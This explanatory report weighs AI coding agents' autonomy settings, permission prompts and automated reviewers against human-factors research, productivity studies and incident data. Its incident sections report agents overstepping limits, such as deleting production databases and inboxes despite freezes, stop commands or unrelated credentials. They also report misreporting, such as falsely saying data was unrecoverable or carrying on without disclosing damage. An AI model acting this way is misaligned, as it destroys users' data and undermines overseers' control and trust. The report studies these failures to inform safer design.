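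Even a real trade-off doesn't rule out high automation, because failures may be rare. Suppose a more autonomous agent saves ten minutes on every task that goes well, but each failure takes four hours longer to repair because the developer hasn't followed the work. If *f* is the share of tasks that fail, the extra autonomy saves time when

(1 − *f*) × 10 > *f* × 240, which gives *f* < 4%.

At a 1% failure rate, the developer gains about 7.5 minutes per task on average. This calculation applies only to failures that someone can repair, and it assumes the same failure rate at both levels of autonomy.

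### The nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. A student who has just learned a simulated task may lose track of it more easily than someone with years of training.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the theory with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation didn't worsen the crews' handling of faults or reduce their workload. Their awareness of the situation improved, but this result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

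An earlier experiment at a simulator run by EDF, the French electricity company, also found no loss. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people handled failures. But most of the participants were engineers who worked alone, and they didn't have to use the automated system.

In a third study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and crews stepped in when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of what the plant was doing. They examined 17 probable cases with the help of experts and concluded that the expected decline in performance hadn't occurred.

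Wickens and colleagues object that the 2020 experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the software guiding the crews kept working. Good guidance should help people deal with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the guidance disappears or gives the wrong instruction.

The distinction matters for agents too. If a server crashes while an agent is correctly following instructions, the failure resembles the broken valve, and a more autonomous agent might help the user recover. If an agent deletes the wrong branches, the agent itself has failed, and the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about that case.

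Wickens and colleagues also question how the experiment measured awareness. Crews had to say which readings were important, so an operator could score well without knowing whether a particular valve was open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a moderate effect. When the crews rated their own performance, they did report more of the problems the theory predicts. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question is still open for complex work.

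Railway signalling offers some further support for high automation among professionals. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption. Performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation, though a middle level provided much of the benefit. The disruption was again to the trains, which is different from a failure of the automation.

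Users of AI agents probably fall between the students and the nuclear crews. A professional developer knows the project well, but nobody requires them to practise recovering from an agent's mistakes. Someone who uses an agent because they can't code may have even less skill to draw on than the students, who at least learned the task by hand.

Showing people what the automation is doing may not close that gap. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays helped operators when the automation controlled individual components, but not when it carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent does. A detailed activity log may therefore do little to help the user take over.

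### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why even a skilled operator may struggle to take over from an automated system. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify, which leaves the operator with the hardest parts and without the practice that the easy parts provided.

An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. They may also be unable to tell whether a fault or their own mistakes are causing the swings. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so a takeover requires more skill than normal operation.

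Knowledge of the current situation fades too. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act without that preparation.

Claude Code's auto mode hands over control in a similar way when it calls back a user who may have been away for an hour. The user has to decide on the one action that the agent and the reviewer couldn't resolve, without having seen the fifty before it. Since the agent can usually wait, it should show the user the earlier actions before asking for a decision.

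Bainbridge also argues that watching for rare faults is "humanly impossible", since even motivated people can't keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A user can approve an agent's permission prompt with even less attention, since it only takes pressing Enter.

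If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more information, faster than a person can, the person can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge concludes that the person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. This is another reason for permission prompts to state an action's consequences.

She suggests that operators stay in practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short time on each shift, or by training on a simulator if that isn't practical. When stopping is simple and cheap, she thinks the system should shut itself down. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it's too late to correct. A coding agent can hide a fault in a similar way if it works around a failing test without telling the user.

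Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and industry examples, not an experiment of her own. The nuclear results are a reason not to assume that every professional loses touch in this way. But licensed crews train on simulators, which is one of the remedies she proposed. She expected the most reliable systems to need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

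### How many alarms a person can handle

Process plants use alarms to get operators' attention. Under ISA-18.2, a US standard for alarm management, about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

An alarm flood contributed to an explosion that injured 26 people at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. An electrical storm had disrupted the plant that morning. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in equipment downstream. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator. That is about 125 alarms per operator every ten minutes, more than 12 times the threshold for an alarm flood.

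By the same measure, forty permission prompts spread over an eight-hour day would be acceptable, because they average fewer than one every ten minutes. The developer who complained of clicking something every ten seconds was answering 60 prompts every ten minutes, six times the flood threshold. A daily total can hide this problem, because an agent may send most of its prompts during one busy half-hour.

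The alarm thresholds don't transfer exactly to an agent's requests. An operator may need several minutes to diagnose an alarm and respond, while the volunteers who approved or refused an agent's requests typically took 16 to 39 seconds. The thresholds also come mostly from industry experience rather than from experiments that measure how many alarms people miss at each rate. Alarms tend to arrive together because one fault sets off many of them, whereas an agent can hold its second request until the user has answered the first.

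The industry's definition of an alarm may be more useful than its numbers. Under the standard, an alarm must indicate something abnormal that requires a timely response from the operator. Plants review their alarms one by one, write down how the operator should respond to each, and remove those that need no action. Most permission prompts would fail this test, because they report normal work and the expected response is to approve it.

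An agent's maker could review prompts in the same way. If users approve nearly every request to run a project's tests, a standing rule could allow the tests, ideally inside a sandbox. If one task needs permission to contact five related websites, the agent could ask once. But a high approval rate doesn't by itself justify removing a prompt, since users also approve most dangerous commands. To decide, the maker could consider what would happen if the user approved without reading, much as plant staff consider what would happen if the operator did nothing.

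Bainbridge warned in 1983 that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators. She still thought people needed alarms to notice rare events, and even alarms to show that other alarms had failed. For agents, this supports monitoring the automated reviewer. If the reviewer suddenly stops blocking anything, someone should find out whether the agent has improved or the reviewer has broken.

### Automation that adjusts to the operator

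Designers usually fix the level of automation in advance, and *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected problems to that practice. Adaptive automation changes the level during the work, taking over tasks when the operator is overloaded and returning them when the operator has attention to spare.

To do this, the system has to estimate how busy or tired someone is. It can use the demands of the situation, such as an aircraft's approach to landing, or the person's recent performance. Researchers have also tried to classify an operator's condition from physical measurements such as brain activity and heart rate. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) reviews this work and the origins of adaptive automation.

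In an experiment that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy published in 1996, people in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed, and during the first 40 minutes they noticed few of the failures. The researchers then had some of them do the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, these people caught significantly more of its failures than those who had used the automation throughout.

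The researchers returned the task to everyone in one group and only to people who had been monitoring poorly in another. Both groups improved, so a simple schedule may be enough, without measuring how well each person is monitoring. For a coding agent, this would mean occasionally asking the developer to choose and delete the old branches themselves. But the simulation lasted only 90 minutes, and a developer with a deadline may be less willing to give up the agent's help.

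Planting fake dangerous commands to keep users alert could make them stop trusting the agent. Bainbridge advises against raising the apparent failure rate of an automatic system for this reason. A user who has caught several fakes might also dismiss a real danger as another test.

Switching autonomy levels creates its own difficulties. The operator of an experimental undersea manipulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s could take over by pulling on a control arm. Because the robot's arm had moved by then while the control arm had stayed still, the system had to resolve the mismatch before manual control could resume. A developer who takes over from an agent faces a similar mismatch between the project they remember and its current state.

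Claude Code's rule for returning control to the user doesn't account for how busy they are. Response times could roughly measure this without any sensors. If a developer starts approving every command within a second, the agent could send routine commands to an automated reviewer instead and hold deletions until the developer has time to look. It shouldn't give itself more access in response, because fast approvals may only mean that the developer has stopped reading.

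## What fewer interruptions do for output

A permission prompt takes time even when the user answers it correctly. The user has to read the request, respond, and then find their place again in their own work. The agent does nothing until the user responds. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically spent 16 seconds on each of the simplest prompts, and at that speed forty prompts a day take about 11 minutes. Prompts also break the user's concentration, but that effect is harder to measure.

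An agent can lose hours waiting for approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had needed approval at 10:05, it could have sat idle until the engineer came back in the morning.

People also wait for agents. In a trial of early-2025 tools, developers spent 9% of their time waiting for the AI, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026). A developer who fills that time with other work may be slower to notice the next prompt and so keep the agent waiting longer.

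### When Cursor made its agent the default

Cursor, the code editor, released a coding agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used the change to estimate what agents do for output. He compared 24 organisations that had Cursor with eight that didn't, and counted merges, the code changes that a team accepts into its project. Weekly merges rose by 39% after the agent became the default, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*

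The method, called difference-in-differences, removes growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose weekly merges rose from 100 to 150 at the companies with Cursor and from 100 to 108 at the others. The estimated effect would be a 39% increase (150/108 ≈ 1.39) instead of 50%.

A default change helps this kind of study because the provider chooses the date. If Sarkar had compared developers who switched the agent on with those who didn't, the result would partly have reflected their keenness to try it. Madrian and Shea's pension study had the same advantage.

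The companies still chose whether to buy Cursor, and eight is a small comparison group. Anything else that changed for Cursor's customers in the same months, such as better models, would also count towards the 39%. And the new default had an agent generate code, which is a much bigger change than removing permission prompts from an agent people already use.

Sarkar found no significant change over the next six months in how often teams reverted merged code. The share of bug fixes fell, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). The average number of lines and files per merged change stayed stable, according to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's post about the study, so developers probably didn't inflate the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. These signs are reassuring, but a study of 32 organisations could miss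 a moderate rise in reverts.

### What the vendors count

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures that relate more directly to prompts. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often under Auto-review than under manual approval, which fits their snapshot, where stops fell from 720 to three. Counting interruptions doesn't measure how long each one lasted or how much more work got done.

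Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. How much this helps depends on how quickly the user answered each interruption. Suppose the agent ran for two minutes between interruptions before the change and runs for 18 minutes now. The table shows the share of time the agent spends working.

| Time between prompts | User answers in 20 seconds | User answers in 10 minutes |
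|---|---:|---:|
| 2 minutes | 86% | 17% |
| 18 minutes | 98% | 64% |

The attentive user gets about 15% more work time from the agent, and the distracted one gets nearly four times as much. The benefit therefore goes mostly to people who run several agents at once or leave them unattended. The nine-fold figure may overstate the effect of removing prompts, because auto mode discourages clarifying questions and people may choose it for longer tasks.

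Only one of the vendors' figures measures output. Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. It published this figure before auto mode became the default, so the users had either chosen the mode or worked for a company that had. Anthropic doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences between them and other users. If auto mode users already shipped ten pull requests a month while their colleagues shipped eight, the 25% gap would appear even if auto mode had no effect.

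Anthropic could now run a better test by comparing the change in output among Team customers with the change among enterprise customers, who got the new default later.

### Microsoft's rollout

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on 15 months of earlier data and on colleagues who never used either tool. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

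As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. The method should have found no effect, and it estimated a change of −1.1%, well within the margin of error. But engineers who try a tool in its first week may differ from their colleagues in ways that only matter later, which this check could miss. For example, more of the early users may have been about to finish a product.

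The researchers also compared each engineer's own weeks, which avoids comparing keen engineers with reluctant ones. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days. But people may use agents most in weeks when their tasks suit agents, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the pattern as an association. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

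The study covers agents in whatever permission mode the engineers used, so it doesn't isolate the effect of permission prompts, but it does offer a comparison for Anthropic's 25%. If both figures were causal, switching to auto mode would add about as much output as adopting a command-line agent. That seems unlikely for most users, although Microsoft's engineers already had AI tools in their editors, which probably reduced what the command-line agents could add.

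Good randomised evidence on newer agents is hard to get. In an early-2025 trial by the research organisation METR, AI slowed 16 experienced developers down by 19%, but the tools were much weaker than newer agents and people used them interactively. METR (2026) had selection problems in its next experiment and proposed shorter, more intensive ones.

### From code written to software released

*Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that merged pull requests measure the volume of output, and more output isn't necessarily more valuable. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further by combining public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

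Agents that work alongside a developer, such as Claude Code run locally, increased the lines of code written by 741%, but pull requests rose by 65% and software releases rose by only 20%. More new apps appeared across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

The study also gives a rough idea of what more autonomy adds. Commits, the saved changes in a project's history, were 140% above the starting level for developers with autocomplete and a local agent. Adding an agent that completes tasks unattended raised this to 180%, or about 17% more commits than with the first two tools alone, a much smaller gain than that from getting an agent at all.

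Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, their kind of model gives

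*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

- *Y* is the finished output of the stage.
- *X* is the work that arrives from the stage before.
- *H* is the human effort available to deal with it.

All three start at 1. If agents double *X* and people's effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. A tenfold increase in *X* raises it by 26%, and no amount of extra code would raise it much more. Removing prompts mainly increases *X*, so a team that already has more code than it can review would gain little from an agent that never stops to ask.

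Poor code quality can also limit the gains. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. The projects using Cursor produced more at first, but the increase had disappeared by the third month, while code complexity and warnings from automated checks kept rising. The gain among Microsoft's engineers didn't clearly fade over four months. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain the contrast, but they didn't measure complexity, and four months may be too short for its effects to appear.

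### Unchecked mode in a disposable environment

Unchecked mode is easiest to justify in a container that holds a copy of the project, no passwords and no route to anything valuable. If the agent wrecks the container, the developer can delete it and start another. Under the expected-cost rule, a check is worth *p* × *d* × *L*. If one action in 1,000 ruins the container (*p*), a reviewer catches 89% of those actions (*d*) and a replacement costs $1 (*L*), each check saves less than a tenth of a cent on average, so even a fast automated reviewer may not be worth the delay.

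Developers seem to accept this reasoning. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. A programmer commented in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter that handing work to agents in Docker containers and reviewing the resulting branch saved more time than working with an agent interactively.

The argument for fewer interruptions is strongest when software can score the result. Nuro's overnight agents try to improve its driving system's measured performance, so an experiment that makes performance worse shows up in the score. Nuro uses auto mode for this work, but an unchecked agent in a sealed container could run the same experiments without waiting for reviews.

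The size of the speedup is uncertain. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review is slower than full access, but don't say by how much. With so few stops left, most of the remaining delay would come from the time each review takes and from mistaken refusals. Anthropic has stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens, or units of text, that auto mode's reviewer uses. An engineer at Gusto who wanted the speed of bypass mode told Vorwerck that auto mode was the better choice.

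A container can also hold more value than it seems to. If an agent deletes seven hours of its own unsaved work at 5 a.m., the loss is much more than $1. Saving copies outside the container reduces that risk. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but this argument applies only to those that are properly isolated.

### Review moves to the end

The agent's work eventually leaves the container, and someone has to decide whether to merge the three pull requests waiting in the morning. Some of the time saved on prompts may therefore go to review. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3% of respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring.

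Suppose a developer saves the 11 minutes a day that forty prompts would take, or about 53 minutes a week, and now ships ten pull requests a week instead of eight. If a colleague needs 30 minutes to review each one, the two extra reviews take an hour. The team still gains two pull requests, but the colleague spends more time on the extra reviews than the developer saves. If the colleague has no spare hour, the extra pull requests wait or are approved unread.

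Longer runs may also produce more work that nobody uses. Cursor's *Insights Lab* reports that longer conversations with its cloud agents in June 2026 were more likely to lead to a pull request, but the share of those pull requests that people merged fell from 67% to 59%. The total number merged still rose, but reviewers or authors had to deal with eight more unmerged pull requests for every 100 opened.

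In many public projects, the later review doesn't seem to happen. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Of these, 44.3% showed no human reviewer. In Amplifying's sample of 268 from July and August, the share was 54.5%. The samples are small, and a developer may have read the agent's work without leaving a review on GitHub. Still, a company can't assume that a final human review will catch mistakes nobody checked for earlier.

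Developers also ask AI to help with the extra reading. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi), a study of 500 companies that Cursor carried out with Sarkar, found that requests about code review rose by 51% between July 2025 and March 2026. Cursor attributes this to developers managing more AI-written code, but messages of all kinds rose by 44% per user, so review requests grew only slightly faster than messages overall.

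Reviewing unreleased code at the end isn't necessarily worse than reviewing it along the way, because the reviewer can run tests on a finished change and read it when they have time. But a review at the end can't replace a check before the agent deletes a shared branch or sends a message.

### A measurement from outside software

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang et al., 2026) compares Perplexity's Search, which answers questions, with Computer, the company's general-purpose agent. Computer worked on its own for about 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. On matched tasks, the researchers estimated that a person using Search would need 269 minutes, while Computer took 36.

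That is an 87% reduction, but it comes from comparing an agent with a person who does most of the work. It doesn't show how much time an agent user would save by turning off prompts. The saving could be much smaller for someone whose agent spends most of its time reading and asks only before it sends the result.

Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users still keep those last prompts. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve Slack messages or emails. At Nuro, the engineer with the overnight agent switches back to approving each comment himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code.

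## What goes wrong, and how often

The time an agent saves matters little if it destroys something important. Several users and companies have published detailed accounts of agents doing serious damage. These accounts are good evidence of how agents fail, but not of how often.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an agent from Replit, whose product builds and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, without asking him first.

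The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the model that the software did not enforce. A standing rule or a permission prompt would have stopped the command before it ran, however the model interpreted the instruction.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway and got the data back, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

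Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its system for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most important change, because an agent without access to the production database can't delete it, even if it ignores an instruction.

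### Summer Yue's inbox

An even more explicit instruction failed in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's AI lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main one, it deleted more than 200 emails without asking.

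In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue's explanation is that the agent lost her instruction when the software compacted, or shortened, their long conversation. It also kept going despite her repeated commands to stop. Fortune (2026) quotes her description of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut it down.

Yue had asked for something very like manual approval, but only through an instruction to the model. Claude Code's Manual mode enforces the check in software, so compaction can't remove it. Yan uses the incident to argue that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary.

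The weeks of successful tests also gave false reassurance. Yue blamed the compaction on the size of her main inbox, so more tests on the small one might never have revealed the problem. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later acknowledged breaking her instruction and apologised. Despite the apology, the same thing could happen to another inbox unless someone changes what the software allows.

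### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, which developers use for testing. The agent ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway that held PocketOS's production database.

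The founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how the agent gained the access it needed to delete the data. The agent searched for an access token, a key that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

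Crane doesn't mention a permission prompt from Cursor or say which approval mode was in use, so it is unclear whether prompts were off or a standing rule allowed the command. A prompt might have helped, because the command contained the word `volumeDelete` and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a user who expected the agent to stay in staging could easily have approved it.

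PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware, so the main harm was several days of disruption.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, confirms the deletion. Crane had complained that all Railway tokens carried full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but admits that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company extended this to commands sent by software. This protects customers whatever mode an agent runs in, and whether or not Railway has dealt with its maker.

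### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), stopped working. According to The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times's sources said the outage lasted 13 hours.

Amazon rejects this description. It says the event was brief, affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It blames "misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action.

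The two accounts could both be true, since an agent could have chosen a destructive action and a badly configured role could have let it through. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that AWS didn't require a second person to approve such changes at the time. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

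Replit, Railway and Amazon responded mainly by changing what an agent could access, how long a deletion took to become final, or who else had to approve it. Those changes work even if the next model is no better at following instructions.

### Counting reports of damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compiles 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. About 70% came from GitHub issues, where developers report software problems. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated damage.

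The researchers assigned one or more causes to each report.

| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Safeguards in the surrounding software | 218 |
| The model's own behaviour | 168 |
| User review | 105 |
| – Actions approved automatically | 80 |
| – Uninformative prompts | 31 |

User review contributed to 36% of the reports, and at least six reports are counted in both of the last two rows. The researchers also blame automatic approval partly on the prompts, since some users turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of them.

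Models failed to follow the user's instructions in 56 reports. In 28 of these, compaction had removed the instruction, as happened to Yue. In another 50 reports, the model understood the task but went beyond it. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code.

The damage was often lasting. Among confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks whose reversibility was known, 40% involved a loss that the user couldn't fully reverse, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. In 42%, the harm extended outside the project folder, where version control usually doesn't help. Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about the damage, since it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

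### Why the reports don't give a rate

The collection doesn't include a count of total agent use, so we can't use it to calculate how often things go wrong. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but Claude Code may have had more users, or more users who file public complaints.

The same gap makes it impossible to tell whether automatic approval is dangerous. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Suppose the other 210 reports came from sessions with some manual approval. Sessions with automatic approval would then be overrepresented among the reports if they made up 20% of all sessions, but underrepresented if they made up 40%, which is roughly the range between new and experienced Claude Code users.

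| Share of sessions with automatic approval | Reports per session, compared with other sessions |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 52% more |
| 40% | 43% fewer |

The same 80 reports could make automatic approval look either riskier or safer. The security company Adversa AI's list of nine major incidents from 2025 and 2026 has the same limitation. The user had switched the checks off in some of these incidents, as with Cursor's unchecked mode in June 2025, but the checks were on in others, as when Claude Code deleted every file a user owned on a Linux system that October.

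Public reports also omit a lot, because some people never notice the damage and a company that quietly restores its database has little reason to disclose the incident. Some reports may also be wrong. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covered a developer's claim about Claude Code from a Reddit post the developer had since deleted.

The cause of an incident may be uncertain even when the damage is clear. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Swedish newspaper report that an agent had erased the finished episodes of a reality series. The broadcaster's programme director blamed "human factor" and a failed backup, and denied that an agent had acted independently. Landymore notes that this doesn't rule out AI involvement. Anyone counting agent incidents has to decide whether to include this one.

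AI can also contribute to a failure without any agent exceeding its instructions. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) links some of the outages of November 2026 to faulty patches for security flaws that AI had found. Those outages are not evidence for or against any particular autonomy setting.

Records of well-documented cases can omit the autonomy setting too. In February 2026, engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a command destroyed his company's database and its automatic snapshots, putting two and a half years of data at risk. AWS later restored a snapshot. The AI Incident Database records that the command "was allowed to run", which could mean that Grigorev approved it or that a setting let it run without his approval.

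### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

- The severity scale ran from a reversible change to a scratch file (0), through deleting rows from a production database (7), to irreversible harm across a company, such as leaking all its source code (10).
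- The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Of the flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested. It also did worse in the experiment with planted commands, and these sessions show the same pattern among people doing their own work.

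The 6.3% is a share of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Readers can't calculate an overall rate unless Anthropic also publishes how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the auto mode ones.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
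| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Auto mode would now look slightly worse. The order reverses if the systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. That could happen if those sessions were longer, or if a command that the reviewer blocked was enough to trigger a flag. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions less often, its real advantage would be larger than in the published figures. Neither calculation includes harm in unflagged sessions.

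People also choose modes to suit their work. If users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious damage. In May and June, users also had to turn on auto mode themselves, so they may have been more experienced than those who kept the default.

Comparing sessions may also understate auto mode's advantage per action, because an agent in auto mode may take many more actions before it stops, which gives it more chances to do harm. Anthropic didn't publish the number of flagged sessions, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap could be due to chance.

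### Almost a million tool calls

The closest available figure to a denominator is Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible on its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. That is about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls sampled. Claude also classified 73% of all sampled calls as having a person involved in some way, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

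The 73% is an upper limit. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found nobody involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. For example, it could mistake a customer's message, passed to an agent for analysis, for a user's instructions. So at least 27% of the calls, about 270,000, had no human involvement that Claude could detect. Even when a person was involved, they may not have approved the particular action.

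Anthropic didn't publish the number of irreversible calls made with nobody involved, which would be the most useful figure. If people were as likely to be involved in irreversible calls as in others, there would be at least 2,200 such calls. There could be far fewer, because developers have more reason to require approval before an agent emails a customer than before it reads a file.

All these figures measure opportunities for harm. The study didn't measure what share of the irreversible calls were serious mistakes. If one in 1,000 were, there would be about eight such mistakes per million total calls, and if one in 100 were, about 80.

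The sample has other problems as an estimate of exposure. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls came from security tests, with nothing real at stake. Agents that work in many small steps appear more often than agents that do the same job in a few. It can also be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. PocketOS's founder feared for days that the deletion was permanent, and Replit's agent said a database was lost when it could be recovered.

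### What a usable incident rate needs

An incident rate divides harmful events by the amount of use that could have produced them:

*R*(*s*, *m*, *k*) = *N*(*s*, *m*, *k*) / *E*(*m*, *k*)

- *N* is the number of harmful events of at least severity *s*.
- *m* is the autonomy mode in force when the event happened.
- *k* is the type of task.
- *E* is the exposure, the total number of actions or working hours in that mode on that type of task.

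Researchers could compare Waymo's taxis with human drivers because they knew how many miles each had driven and used the same criteria for which crashes to count. Agent providers already have much of the equivalent data, since they can count an agent's actions and see which mode it is in. Failures are harder to count, because a provider may never learn that an agent deleted the wrong branch.

The breakdown by task is essential because people use different modes for different work. In this invented example, manual approval is safer for both kinds of work but looks more dangerous when the two are combined.

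| Type of work | Manual approval | Automated reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Local project files | 2 events in 200,000 actions (1 per 100,000) | 18 in 900,000 (2 per 100,000) |
| Production systems | 40 in 800,000 (5 per 100,000) | 8 in 100,000 (8 per 100,000) |
| All work | 42 in 1,000,000 (4.2 per 100,000) | 26 in 1,000,000 (2.6 per 100,000) |

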